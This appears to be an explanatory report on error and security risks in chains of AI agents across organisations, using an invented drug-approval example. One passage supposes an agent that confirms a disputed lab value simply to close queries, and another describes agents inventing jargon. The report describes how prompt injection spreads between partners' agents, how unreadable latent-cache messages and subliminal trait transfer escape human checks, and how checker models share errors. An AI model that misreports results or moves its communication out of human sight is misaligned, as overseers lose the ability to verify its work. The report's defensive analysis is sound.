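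The main remedy is for both organisations to write down what each field means, including the unit, the cut-off and which patients count. A name such as alt_over_3x_limit is harder to misread than liver_adverse_events. Each file should carry the version number of the definitions, so that the receiving software can reject a version it doesn't support. The organisations should also agree in writing who may change a definition and with how much notice. In the British child benefit case, a version number would have helped only if the Home Office had treated the longer period as a new version. In drug approvals, regulators prescribe some of these formats and definitions.

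Fields also need an explicit value for "unknown". Suppose 20 of the 200 patients on the new medicine have no usable ALT result, and 12 of the other 180 are above three times the limit. If the system treats a blank as normal, the rate is 12 out of 200, or 6%. Among the patients with a result it is 6.7%, and if all the missing results were high it would be 16%. The drug maker can calculate the last two rates only if the file distinguishes a missing result from a normal one. Separating "not measured", "measured but unusable" and "not sent" also helps, because each calls for a different response. A format that requires a number for every patient is worse than one that allows blanks, because a language model then has no valid way to report a smudged reading and is more likely to guess.

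Finally, both sides should test their definitions on examples, because two agents can say they mean the same thing by "adverse event" and still count differently. Each organisation can run the same ten invented patients, including some borderline ones, through its own system, and people can then compare the answers. A patient with an ALT of 80 U/L would expose the two contractors' disagreement, because only one of them would count her. The organisations should repeat the test whenever either side changes its model or definitions. The test will only find disagreements that the examples cover, so the people who know the data best should choose the examples.

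### What the agent protocols leave open

Two widely used protocols standardise the connection between systems. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP) sets out how an agent connects to tools and data sources, including the format for describing what a tool does and which inputs it takes. Google announced the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) in April 2025 for communication between agents. Each agent publishes an "agent card" describing what it can do, and the agents then exchange messages, tasks and results in a common format. Such a protocol would save the laboratory and the contractor from building a custom connection, but it would not define which ALT values count as an adverse event. They would still have to agree on their fields, and they could still send the results as plain sentences.

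The protocols also leave gaps in security. According to Chen and colleagues, the 2026 A2A specification lets an agent sign its card but provides no such protection for messages and results. A company can therefore check the card that a partner's agent presents, but the protocol alone doesn't let it check that a laboratory result arrived unchanged. An encrypted connection protects data between two machines, but it doesn't help if the file passes through an intermediary that can open and alter it. Other researchers have found weaknesses in A2A's identifiers, the labels that tie messages to a particular exchange.

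Several research groups proposed signatures for messages, tool requests and delegated tasks during 2025 and 2026, so this technology was still developing in late 2026. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, signing worked well against tampering in transit. When an intermediary rewrote a requirement, Qwen3-8B made a bad decision in 44 of 48 tasks with JSON fields and in 38 with the unsigned list. With the signed list it made none, because the system detected the change and stopped. But this meant that none of the tasks were completed, so an attacker who only wants to stop the work could still succeed.

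### How prompt injection spreads between organisations

A language model receives its instructions and its data as one stream of text and may confuse the two. In a prompt injection, an agent reads text from outside, such as a web page or a supplier's document, and wrongly treats part of it as an instruction. If the agent then copies that text into its output, or writes something false because of it, the next organisation's agent receives the result from a known partner. The receiving organisation can't inspect its partner's agent, and it may apply weaker rules to a long-standing contractor than to strangers. Prompt Infection, a 2024 study cited by Chen and colleagues, showed that injected instructions can pass from agent to agent in this way.

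Shopping agents provide an example that crosses a company boundary. AP2, a protocol for purchases by agents, uses signed records to prove what a customer authorised. In a 2026 study by Louck and colleagues, wording in a seller's product description led customers' agents to add items to their baskets that the customers had not intended to buy. The signatures on the purchases were still valid because they covered the transaction, not the agents' reasoning.

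Injection can also expose data inside a single company. Wang and colleagues mention a case where AI summaries in Slack, a workplace messaging service, revealed content from private channels. The security company PromptArmor described this as indirect prompt injection.

Named fields reduce the risk, because a field that accepts only a number can't carry a sentence. Some risk remains, because many formats include a comment field and an injected instruction can still make the sending agent enter a false number. Signing doesn't prevent false entries either. Chen and colleagues added a single misleading line to the input before the first model drew up its list, so the genuine signatures protected a list that was already wrong. Bad decisions with the signed list rose from 15% to 38% with Qwen3-8B, from 11% to 64% with gpt-oss-20b and from 17% to 97% with gemma-4-12b.

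Software checks on the list before signing blocked all of these attacks, but they also refused 46%, 11% or 22% of harmless requests, depending on the model. This was close to a best case for the defence, because Chen and colleagues derived the checks' word lists from the same fixed templates that they used for the attacks, whereas a real attacker would vary the wording. Using a second language model as a guard can be expensive. In another study that Chen and colleagues cite, such a guard used 35 times as many tokens (the units of text that providers charge for) as a simple integrity check, and it blocked up to 44% of harmless outputs.

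Other defences assume that some injections will succeed and try to limit the damage. CaMeL, a 2025 design, draws up a plan from the user's request and prevents outside data from changing it, while ordinary software decides which actions may use that data. FIDES labels data by how far the system can trust it and keeps the labels attached as the data moves. Both designs govern a single agent's actions, so they don't show a receiving organisation what happened earlier in the chain. An organisation can also bar an agent that reads outside documents from sending data or making payments. One 2026 study found that checking each step against the original request reduced unauthorised actions.

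For the laboratory result, the contractor could let its program read only the fields with fixed formats and send the comment to a person. The doubt about patient 0147 would still reach the program, because "preliminary" is one of the few values permitted in result_status. Anything the laboratory can express only in a sentence would have to wait until someone reads it.

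## Deciding whether to allow messages that people cannot read

A latent message contains only a model's internal numbers, so people cannot read it later as they could the text in a comment field. Researchers developed such messages mainly to save time and to keep information that a written summary would lose. An organisation deciding whether to allow them has to weigh those gains, which are smaller than the headline figures suggest, against losing the checks that depend on text.

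### How one model passes its internal state to another

A language model splits text into tokens and turns each token into a long list of numbers. The lists pass through a series of layers, and each layer adjusts them using information from earlier tokens. These intermediate lists are the model's hidden activations. The model predicts the next token from the activations in the last layer.

At each layer the model also computes two further lists for every token. The key determines how strongly the token influences later ones, and the value contains the information it contributes to them. The model stores both in a key-value cache, a short-term memory of the text, so that it doesn't have to process the whole text again for each new token it writes. Even Qwen3-8B, a fairly small open model, stores about 74,000 numbers per token across its 36 layers. The laboratory's message about patient 0147,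 at roughly 50 tokens, would become about 3.7 million numbers.

When two models exchange text, the second must process the message to build its own cache. In a latent handoff, it receives the first model's cache instead. The cache needs no translation if both are copies of the same model. *Agent Primitives* (2026) describes how to join the two caches layer by layer and renumber the positions, so that the second model can continue as if it had processed a single text.

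Some systems also leave out the text in which a model would normally reason. *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (Zou, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) introduces LatentMAS, in which an agent feeds its last-layer activations back in as its next input, typically for 40 to 80 steps. It then passes its whole cache to the next agent, and only the last agent produces text. This is more serious for oversight than passing on the cache of a document, because anyone with the document and the same model can rebuild that cache, whereas LatentMAS's intermediate steps never existed as text.

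Different models can't use each other's caches directly. *Prefill-Free Cross-Family KV Cache Transfer for Heterogeneous Multi-Agent LLMs* (Yun, Lim and colleagues, 2026) describes three mismatches that a learned translator has to handle. Models split text differently (Qwen3 treats "unbelievable" as one token, Ministral-3 as three), they have different numbers of layers, and each has learned its own way of encoding information, so the same numbers mean different things in different models.

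In *Cache-to-Cache*, Fu, Min and colleagues (2025) trained such a translator on 500,000 general examples and left both language models unchanged. It merges the sender's cache with the receiver's own, and a switch at each layer determines whether to add the sender's contribution. When the translated cache replaced the receiver's instead of merging with it, average accuracy on four tests was 21%, compared with 48% for the full method. The receiver must therefore process the original text as well. *Think Before You Speak* (2026) needs no trained translator when the two caches have identical dimensions, but both models still start from the same text. In the invented drug approval, the drug maker's agent would still need the contractor's table.

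### What latent messages gain

The table shows the main results for the two best-known methods and for HeteroFold, the translator that Yun and colleagues developed for models from different families.

| Method | Models | Tasks | Accuracy compared with text | Speed compared with text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cache-to-Cache (Fu and colleagues) | Different models, mostly very small | Four multiple-choice tests | 3.1 to 5.4 points higher on average | About 2.5 times as fast |
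| LatentMAS (Zou and colleagues) | Copies of one model | Nine tests of maths, science, common sense and programming | 2.8% to 4.6% higher on average | 4 to 4.3 times as fast |
| HeteroFold (Yun and colleagues) | Llama, Qwen and Ministral models | Nine question-answering tests | Lower in 47 of 54 comparisons | 10.7 times as fast for one pair and a very long text |

Cache-to-Cache saves time because the sender doesn't have to write a message, which is slow. In one test, a question took 1,596 milliseconds with text, and the sender spent 1,312 of these writing an 80-token message. With the cache, the question took 445 milliseconds. HeteroFold instead saves time because the receiver doesn't have to process a long document that the sender has already processed.

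The accuracy gains are less convincing. The small receiver in Cache-to-Cache averaged 37% on the four tests by itself and 48% with help from a different model. But it reached 46% with help from a second copy of itself, so only about 1.5 points of the 11-point gain depended on using a different model. LatentMAS beat text by 3.3 points in several tests on the AIME, an American mathematics competition, but each test has 30 questions, so this is one more correct answer.

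HeteroFold's losses matter more for a chain that carries measurements. Llama solved 55% of school mathematics problems when it received them through Qwen's cache, and 86% when it processed the text itself. Such problems depend on exact numbers, as do laboratory results. In a separate test, groups of agents had to pool information to reach a decision, and HeteroFold did about as well as text.

A better score also doesn't prove that the receiver used the message. Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026) tested this in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?* by replacing the cache with one from a different question, which should lower accuracy if the content matters. On school mathematics problems, LatentMAS with Qwen3-8B scored 93.7% with either cache. Across three sizes of Qwen3, any benefit from the right cache was smaller than the gain over text that Zou and colleagues had reported. The receiver could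 solve these problems alone, so the sender had little to add.

The result was very different when only the sender had the facts. The sender received four invented names with matching code words, and the receiver had to say which name went with a given code word. With the correct cache, the receiver answered all 500 questions correctly in each of three runs. With the cache of an uninformative list, it got 117 to 126 right, about the same as guessing. Latent messages between copies of one model can therefore carry information. The translator released with Cache-to-Cache failed this test. Its receiver got 114 to 117 of 500 right with the correct cache and 104 to 126 with a mismatched one, although it got almost everything right when the facts were in its prompt. Cheng and colleagues tested only one released version, and they don't claim that its benchmark gains are false. A second audit, *Do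 Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (2026), also concludes that overall scores can't show what a latent message contributes.

In the same experiment, when the receiver got the cache from a different question, its answer matched that other question's facts about 64% of the time. In a real chain, if software attached the wrong patient's cache to a laboratory result, the next agent might well report the wrong patient's value, and nobody could spot the mistake by looking for a patient number.

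### Use between organisations

None of these papers reports a deployment between organisations. Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026) come closest in *LatentDx*, where they simulate hospitals helping each other diagnose rare diseases without sharing patient records. They took 8,022 published cases and divided the training cases among invented hospitals. Each hospital's agent looked up similar cases in its own records and sent a short latent block to the agent making the diagnosis.

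With Llama-3.2-3B, LatentDx diagnosed 73% of test cases correctly, compared with 47% for the best method that shared text. With Qwen3-4B, both methods reached 64%. Some of the advantage with Llama may come from training on the diagnosis task, since LatentDx had to learn how to compress the cases. The training was done centrally on pooled data, which hospitals with confidential records can't easily arrange. Wang, Zhao and Ding name real deployments as the next step.

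Messages that people cannot read are harder to exchange when the AI systems belong to different organisations. A company that rents its model through an online service usually receives only text from it, so both partners would have to run their own models or persuade their providers to cooperate. They would then need identical models or a translator for each pair, and a translator may stop working properly when either side updates its model. Ten partners using ten different models would have to maintain many translators, which they wouldn't need if they exchanged text.

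Latent messages are also less confidential than they look, because an attacker with the right software could extract much of a patient's record from data that a compliance officer would see only as numbers. In the hospital simulation, an attacker who knew the models and intercepted an ordinary cache could recover the exact disease code in 97% to 99% of cases, compared with 27% without intercepting anything. The short blocks reduced the recovery rate to about 40%.

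### What oversight loses

When systems exchange text, an organisation can log every handoff and have a person read the log later. It can log latent messages too, but each file will contain millions of numbers that only make sense together with the exact model that produced them, so a reviewer can't read it to check whether the laboratory mentioned the burst red cells.

Automatic checks stop working too. The range check that would flag an ALT of 2.1 U/L needs a number in a field, and a filter for patients' names or suspicious instructions needs text. Prompt injection might still get through, because a cache built from a document also reflects any instructions hidden in it, and the receiving organisation couldn't scan for them or restrict the message to numeric fields.

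Finally, the partners lose evidence they could use in a dispute. Suppose the drug maker's summary calls the liver findings "mild" and the regulator objects. If the contractor sent a table, both companies can compare it with the summary. If it sent a cache, the contractor can claim that the cache contained a warning, and the drug maker can deny it. Even if both kept the cache and the model, they would need an expert to interpret the cache, and experts hired by each side could disagree.

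### Whether decoding can replace text

It is hard to know whether software has translated a latent message into words faithfully. Supporters of latent messages could argue that such translation lets people read them when they need to, and Zou and colleagues built a "debug mode" into LatentMAS for this purpose. But a language model that decodes another model's activations may fill gaps from its own knowledge, and even correctly decoded information isn't necessarily what the next agent acted on.

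Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Reading of Latent Reasoning and Communication*, measured how much software can recover from latent reasoning. They used small models that solve mathematics problems in six latent steps, and a separate reader had to pick the model's eventual answer from four candidates. On the smallest model, their own reader and a much larger language model used as a decoder were each right about 76% of the time. Guessing would be right 25% of the time, so both readers extracted real information, but an auditor who is wrong about one time in four can't settle a dispute about a patient's result.

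The researchers got better results with a narrower task. The sender published a written statement of what its message contained, and the reader used 16 factual questions to check whether the cache matched the statement. When the researchers swapped messages for versions with one fact changed, the reader detected 93% of the swaps and raised false alarms on 5% of genuine messages. A stricter threshold lowered those rates to 84% and about 1%. If each of the dossier's 1,000 figures travelled in its own latent message, there would be about 50 false alarms at the first threshold or 10 at the second, and a person would have to ask the sender for a readable version each time.

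Such a check could help catch accidents, such as software attaching the wrong cache, but it is weaker against other problems. The messages used to test it were artificial, and the reader can answer only the questions that somebody thought to ask, so it won't reveal an unexpected caveat or instruction. In tests with deliberate manipulation, small changes to a cache could alter the receiver's answer and still pass the check in most cases.

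A sender could write a text version alongside the latent message so that nobody has to decode it. But writing took most of the time in the first place. If the sender writes the text afterwards, the chain stays fast, but the next agent will have acted before anyone can read the text. The model would also produce the text separately, so someone would still have to check that it matches the latent message.

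### Data that looks readable

Text and tables can also carry more than a reader sees. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) instructed a language model, the teacher, to love owls and then had it produce only sequences of numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a plain sequence and trained a second model, the student, on the rest. The student named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before the training and more than 60% of the time afterwards, although no owl appeared in the data. Harmful tendencies passed between models in the same way, even after the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

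The effect generally appeared only when teacher and student had started from the same underlying model, and it largely disappeared when they came from different families. Cloud and colleagues also give a mathematical explanation. If two models start from the same internal settings, a small training step that makes the student imitate the teacher's output, whatever that output is about, also moves the student's settings towards the teacher's. The numbers contain no coded message about owls for a careful reader to find.

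This is reassuring for most handoffs, because the student acquired the preference through training, and the preference did not carry over when the researchers only placed the same numbers in a model's prompt. So the drug maker's agent would not pick up odd tendencies this way just by processing the contractor's tables. The risk arises if the drug maker trains its own model on years of those tables and both companies' models descend from the same one. A shared origin is plausible because many firms build on a few popular models. Checking the tables for errors would not help, since every figure could be correct. The drug maker would need to know which model produced its training data and test its own model's behaviour after training.

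Text can also stay readable while the meaning of its words drifts. According to Tech Times UK's *AI Agents Are Talking in Secret Codes Humans Can't Understand* (2026), the New York laboratory Emergence placed agents in experimental "societies" and found that within days, without being told to invent a language, they were creating their own vocabulary, which other agents then adopted. Agents built on DeepSeek's model used "forge-smith" to mean a bot that makes tools for other programs. One Anthropic model wrote of "a paper that ate three cold hands and got more honest each time", which apparently meant that three independent reviewers had examined a study and made it more precise each time.

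The headline is exaggerated, because people could work out several of these terms from context. They resemble office jargon, which a newcomer learns in a few weeks. But a reviewer who opens one message out of thousands has no time to learn them, and might read "cold hands" as a symptom. These agents also interacted for a long time with few constraints, which probably encouraged more drift than a chain that starts afresh with each file would. Reid and colleagues include drift beyond human understanding among the failures they want organisations to guard against.

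Fixed fields limit the problem because they leave little room for new words. For free text, an organisation could regularly give a few messages to someone who knows the subject but hasn't followed the exchange, and ask what they mean. If that person can't explain a term and no agreed definition exists, the agents should go back to ordinary words. This check matters most for agents that keep notes from one task to the next, because the notes can preserve an invented term.

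### When to allow latent messages

Speed could justify latent messages inside one organisation if its agents exchange long documents very often and people are waiting for the answers. A customer service system that passes the same long contract to several agents would be a reasonable candidate. Speed would not justify them in the drug approval, because that project takes months and the time saved would be small. Cache-to-Cache saved about 1.15 seconds per question, so even a separate exchange for each of the 1,000 figures would save only about 19 minutes.

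The organisation should also run both models itself, keep the source documents and final output as text, and have a check that catches errors before anyone acts on them. If it also stores the exact model version, it can rebuild any document's cache, which is a good reason to prefer document caches to LatentMAS-style latent reasoning. Before deploying the system, it should compare the latent version with text on its own tasks, then repeat the test with the wrong caches attached. If accuracy stays the same, the messages add nothing and the organisation can leave them out.

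Before a latent message crosses to another organisation, the partners would need considerably more:

- a text or structured version that both sides treat as the binding one
- test results showing that the receiver reaches the same conclusions from either version
- protection against changes on the way, such as the watermark proposed in *KVMARK* (2026)
- a privacy test of what an outsider could reconstruct
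- an agreement to keep the messages and the exact models for as long as a dispute is possible, and to return to text whenever either side changes its model
- a way of checking the content that also works against someone who is trying to deceive it

The binding text version would use up much of the time that latent messages save, and the published tests don't yet include a check that meets the last requirement. For now, organisations that exchange data should therefore stay with text or named fields. A supplier who proposes latent messages should have to show that the messages work better than both on the customer's own data.

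## Estimating how errors grow along the chain

Text and named fields keep the data readable, but a system can still copy a number wrongly, drop a caveat or apply the wrong definition. To decide how much checking a chain needs, an organisation must estimate how many of these errors will reach the end of the chain. A simple formula gives a first estimate, which experiments and tests of the real chain can correct.

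### A first estimate

Suppose that each step in a chain corrupts any given figure with probability e. The figure gets through one step intact with probability 1 − e, and through n steps with probability (1 − e)^n. In the invented drug approval, four systems handle the data. If each corrupts 0.5% of the figures, the calculation is:

- chance that a figure is still right at the end: 0.995^4 = 0.980
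- expected number of wrong figures: 1,000 × (1 − 0.980) = about 20

When the error rate is this low, multiplying it by the number of steps gives nearly the same answer (4 × 0.5% = 2%). Over 20 steps at the same rate, about 95 of the 1,000 figures would be wrong. With an error rate of 5%, four steps would corrupt about 185. Even in the original example, the chance that all 1,000 figures are right is about one in 500 million.

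The formula assumes that every step has the same error rate, that errors in different figures and at different steps are unrelated, that no step corrects an earlier mistake, and that no figure depends on another. It counts a wrong page number and a wrong liver count as one error each. The 0.5% is invented, so the 20 wrong figures are an illustration rather than a forecast.

### Corrections and shared inputs

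Later steps may correct some mistakes. Suppose that each step after the first corrects a share r of the wrong figures it receives and corrupts a share e of the right ones. The share of wrong figures, w, then changes at each step as follows:

w after the step = (1 − r) × w before + e × (1 − w before)

With e = 0.5% and r = 50%, the number of wrong figures per 1,000 rises from 5 after the laboratory to 7.5, 8.7 and 9.3 after the other three systems. In a longer chain it would level off at e ÷ (e + r), or just under 10, because each system would then correct as many errors as it adds.

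But a system can correct only the errors it can detect. If the laboratory's agent reads 126 as 162, the drug maker's agent can't detect the mistake, because both values are plausible and it doesn't have the instrument's report. For such errors, r is close to zero.

One wrong input can also spoil many figures. If the contractor's agent uses the wrong cut-off for "raised", the liver count is wrong, and so are the percentage, the comparison with the other treatment group and the sentence in the summary. Suppose the 1,000 figures fall into 50 groups of 20, and each group depends on a single input that has a 2% chance of being wrong by the end of the chain. The expected number of wrong figures is still 20, but about 37% of dossiers would contain no errors and the rest would contain about 32 on average. A company that tested one dossier and found no errors could easily conclude that the chain was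 safe.

### Models that make the same mistakes

An obvious remedy is to have a second model check the first. Suppose a checker compares all 1,000 figures with their sources at the end of the chain. If it catches 90% of the 20 wrong ones, two remain. If it tends to make the same mistakes as the model that wrote the dossier, it might catch only 50% and leave ten. Adding another checker helps only if it catches errors the first checker missed, as this table of the remaining wrong figures shows.

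| | Each checker catches 90% | Each checker catches 50% |
|---|---|---|
| One checker | 2 | 10 |
| Two checkers whose misses are unrelated | 0.2 | 5 |
| Two checkers that miss the same errors | 2 | 10 |

Language models tend to make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both were wrong. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, this happened about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another, where most questions had ten options, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

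After allowing for other characteristics such as accuracy, models from the same company agreed more often, but only by about seven percentage points on the larger leaderboard and two on the smaller. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. Buying the checker from a different supplier therefore probably helps a little, but it doesn't make the checker's errors independent.

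Random guessing is a weak baseline, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and people would probably also agree more often than chance. The percentages also don't show how often a checker errs on the items that the author got wrong. Suppose the checker works out each figure itself and flags any difference. If it errs on half of the items the author got wrong, and gives the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases, it will miss 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% of the author's errors.

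Kim and colleagues also used individual models to grade others. Each grader overrated models that were less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company, because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given. An organisation should therefore measure what share of the author model's real errors a checker catches, using answers that people have confirmed.

Asking many models and taking the majority answer has a similar weakness. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model reached 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but there was no way to tell which one from the vote. The weaker models presumably also lowered the vote's accuracy.

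### Repeated editing and rewriting

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) describes an experiment that we can compare with the formula. Nineteen models repeatedly edited real documents from 52 fields, including accounting and music notation. Each edit was paired with another that reversed it. For example, a model split an accounting ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merged them back into one file in date order. A perfect model would return the original document, so the researchers could measure the damage without writing an answer key. Each test ran for 20 edits, each in a fresh session, much like a new system in a chain.

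By the end, the three best models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT 5.4) had lost an average of 25% of the content, and all 19 models had lost an average of 50%. However, 17 of the 19 preserved Python code almost perfectly. Much of the damage came from a few severe errors, so someone who checked only a few lines could easily miss it. Laban and colleagues also gave four models tools for handling files and running code, which made the results about six points worse on average, although the software around the models was basic.

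The table compares five models' measured scores after later edits with the scores the formula predicts from their results after two edits. A score of 100 means the document is intact.

| Model | After 2 edits | After 4: formula | After 4: measured | After 20: formula | After 20: measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 93.7 | 93.5 | 72.2 | 80.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 88.7 | 90.1 | 55.0 | 73.1 |
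| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 88.9 | 89.3 | 55.6 | 71.5 |
| GPT 5 | 91.5 | 83.7 | 80.9 | 41.1 | 48.3 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 83.0 | 86.1 | 39.4 | 64.1 |

Over four edits, the formula is within about three points of the measured results for these models. Over 20 edits, it predicts too much damage for all 19 models. This may be because the most fragile parts of a document break first, or because the tests repeated some edits, as most documents had fewer than ten pairs of edits. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 scored almost the same after two edits but were 16 points apart after 20, so a short test is a poor way to choose a model for a long chain.

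Even Gemini had lost 6.5% of the content after four edits, more than three times the 2% in the drug approval. Restructuring a whole document is harder than copying figures, and newer models may do better. Still, a supplier who claims an error rate of 0.5% per step should have to demonstrate it.

Repeated rewriting can change almost everything in ordinary sentences. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had small models translate short texts into another language and back 100 times. One news report, translated through Thai, was originally about a lorry driver who was fined after his load wrote off a £50,000 car. After ten rounds, it was about a bus that had been fined $50,000. After 100, it was about a small car that had received $50,000 in compensation. A check that looked only for "50,000" would have passed both later versions.

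On news articles, one model, Llama, lost factual accuracy more than four times as fast through Thai as through French. When the chain mixed two models and four foreign languages, the score for preserved facts fell to about 5% after ten rounds. The loss was smaller with a low temperature, which makes a model's choice of words less random, and with a strict prompt not to add, omit or change any details. At the lowest temperature, accuracy through French fell slightly in the first two rounds and then stabilised.

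These models had only seven to nine billion parameters, and few business chains translate text back and forth, so the rate of loss is probably different in business chains. But trying the two settings takes almost no effort.

### Chains that reduced errors

Passing work along can also remove errors. In the experiment with a planner, an executor and a critic, two of the three models did better in a simple chain than alone. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) tracked individual claims through 500 chains of two or three agents, covering ten general topics such as photosynthesis and the Roman Empire. The first agent answered a question. Each later agent saw the question and all the earlier answers, then wrote a new version. Software and a language model split the answers into separate claims and scored each one from 0 (well supported by the facts) to 1 (poorly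 supported).

In the three-agent chains, the average score fell from 0.42 to 0.27. Jamshidi and colleagues followed claims from one agent to the next and classified 35% as corrected, 19% as less wrong, 21% as still wrong and 7% as worse. In 15% of cases, the next agent deleted the claim or changed something that had been right. This helps explain why factual accuracy fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769, even though unsupported claims became rarer. In the drug approval, deleting the laboratory's warning about patient 0147 would also be an error.

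Part of the improvement probably came from the choice of models. The reported averages imply that the main runs always used GPT-5.3 first, DeepSeek-V3 second and Llama 3 70B third, so the model changed with each position. In a separate test of other orders, GPT-5.3 scored about 0.33 when it went last, compared with 0.42 when it went first. This suggests that somewhat more than half of the fall from 0.42 to 0.27 came from working through the chain, and the rest from ending with Llama.

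The agents could also correct each other because their training covered the topics and they had the original question. Patient 0147's ALT is not in any model's training data, so if the drug maker's agent receives only the contractor's table, it has little to use to correct errors in that table. In the same study, a single model with access to reference documents had a factual accuracy of 0.80 to 0.82, better than the chain. Giving each system the sources may therefore help more than adding another system. The paper announces chains of five and seven agents and tests with planted errors, but gives no results for them.

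### Predicting which chains are fragile

In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran each question twice, once with a planted error and once without, and measured how far every agent's input and output differed between the two runs. From these differences they estimated how strongly each agent passes an error on. Their method, REPA, then combines the estimates along the connections between the agents.

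For a simple chain and a single kind of error, the estimate only requires multiplication. If three agents pass on 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8 of an error's size, 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.36 of it reaches the end. Where an error can take several routes, REPA adds their contributions. It also tracks four kinds of error together, because a factual mistake in an agent's input may lead to a different kind of fault in its output, such as an irrelevant answer.

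The main tests used three Qwen models in six arrangements, including a simple sequence, a vote and a debate, on questions that required facts from more than one Wikipedia article. REPA ranked the test conditions by how strongly errors would affect the final answer, and its rankings had an average correlation of 0.84 with the measured ones, where 1 would be a perfect match. A simpler method that related the planted error to the final answer and ignored the steps in between reached 0.47. On a broader benchmark of ten question sets, REPA's correlations averaged 0.81 and ranged from 0.50 to 0.93.

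REPA was much less successful at predicting the size of the effect. On a scale from 0 to 1, its predictions were off by 0.22 to 0.24 on average, hardly better than the simpler method's 0.25 to 0.26. A company could use such a model to decide which handoff to examine first, but not to predict how many of its 1,000 figures will be wrong. The scoring was also not fully blind, because the model that scored the differences was given information about the planted errors and told to ignore it.

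The loss of accuracy also depended on where the error entered. Accuracy fell by 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model, when every agent that used the shared input received the same factual error, but by only about 2 to 4 points when just one agent received it. This is presumably because the other agents still had a clean copy. In the drug approval, data has only one route from the instrument to the summary, so everyone downstream works from the laboratory's error.

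### Agents that act for different parties

In all of these experiments, one team set up every agent, and the agents worked towards the same answer. In a chain between organisations, each agent serves its own organisation, and Reid and colleagues expect conflicting incentives to cause new failures.

Suppose the drug maker's agent asks the contractor's agent whether a smudged reading is 26 or 126. A technician would probably look at the original report. An agent whose task is to close queries quickly might confirm whichever value the question seemed to favour, and the drug maker's agent would then record it as confirmed. Each agent might still pass a test on its own. One side's text can also work against the other side's interests, as it did when a seller's wording led the shopping agents to add unwanted items to the basket. The error formula leaves out such failures because they arise in the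 exchange rather than within either step. The organisations have to test their systems together to find them.

### Measuring a real chain

The most direct way to measure a chain is to run it on data that contains known errors.

1. Get each partner's written consent and agree who will see the results. Keep the test data apart from live work, so that no planted error can reach a real submission.
2. Prepare a practice dossier for which people have confirmed every correct value.
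3. Run it through the joined system unchanged, and count the errors that the chain adds by itself.
4. Run it again with planted errors of the kinds that matter, such as swapped digits, lost units, missing caveats and a wrong cut-off. Don't mark them in any way that the agents could notice.
5. At each handoff, count how many planted errors are still there, and how many the systems have corrected, deleted or turned into different errors. Also count the correct figures that became wrong because of them.
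6. Repeat the runs, because a language model may treat the same file differently each time, and repeat the whole test when a partner changes its model.

Suppose the partners plant 100 errors in the laboratory's file. The contractor's table still contains 70 of them, and the drug maker's summary contains 56. The survival rate, meaning the share of early errors that are still in the final output, is 56%. An approximate 95% interval is:

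0.56 ± 1.96 × √(0.56 × 0.44 ÷ 100) = 0.56 ± 0.10

The true rate is therefore probably between 46% and 66%. With 400 planted errors, the interval would narrow to between 51% and 61%. If none of the 100 errors survived, this calculation would not work, but the true rate could still be as high as about 3%.

Yu and colleagues chose 100 measurements per agent as a practical default. With 100 measurements, the range of their estimates was about a fifth as wide as with five, and 150 narrowed it only a little further. The square root in the calculation predicts roughly this pattern, so there is nothing special about 100.

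The interval is too narrow if errors tend to survive or disappear together. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of errors by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of errors in each dossier and ρ is the correlation between them. If the partners spread the 100 errors over five dossiers and ρ is 0.1, the divisor is 2.9. The 100 errors then carry about as much information as 34 independent ones, and the interval widens to between 39% and 73%.

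The partners can combine these rates with the errors they counted in the unchanged dossier. In the example, 70% of the laboratory's errors survive the contractor's step, and 80% of those (56 of 70) survive the drug maker's. If each of the three systems adds 5 errors to the 1,000 figures, the summary will contain about 2.8 of the laboratory's errors, 4 of the contractor's and all 5 of the drug maker's, or about 12 in total, compared with 15 from the simple formula. The calculation assumes that the contractor's own errors are as easy to catch as the planted ones.

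Planted errors may differ from real ones in ways that no interval accounts for. A swapped digit may be easier to spot than the mistakes a language model typically makes, so the partners should also plant copies of real errors from earlier work. They should report the survival rate for each kind of error separately, because an average of 56% could include one kind, such as a wrong cut-off, that survives every time.

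### When a partner's system cannot be tested

A partner may refuse such a test, perhaps to protect confidential data or because its software supplier doesn't allow it. The company can still give the partner ordinary work with a known answer. If the contract permits it, the drug maker could include a few blood samples whose ALT another laboratory has already measured, and compare the results. This tests the laboratory's staff, instruments and agent together, without the drug maker needing access to any of them. The drug maker could also check a random sample of the figures it receives against the instruments' reports, if it has the right to see them.

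Each partner could instead test its own system and share only the results. REPA gives some reason to think that separate measurements can be combined into a useful ranking, but its developers took all the measurements themselves. A partner has an interest in reporting good numbers, so it should describe its test in enough detail for someone else to repeat it.

The company can test its own steps by replaying old files from the partner with errors added. It can also use the method of Laban and colleagues and have its agent convert a table into another format and back. This needs no answer key, but it misses mistakes that cancel out. For example, if the agent misreads 03/04/2026 as 4 March instead of 3 April and writes it back the same way, the file will return intact.

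If no test is possible, the company can use a range of error rates. Suppose the partner's error rate is between 0.5% and 5%, and the other three systems stay at 0.5%. The dossier would then contain between 20 and 64 wrong figures, and the company should plan its checks for 64 until it has better evidence.

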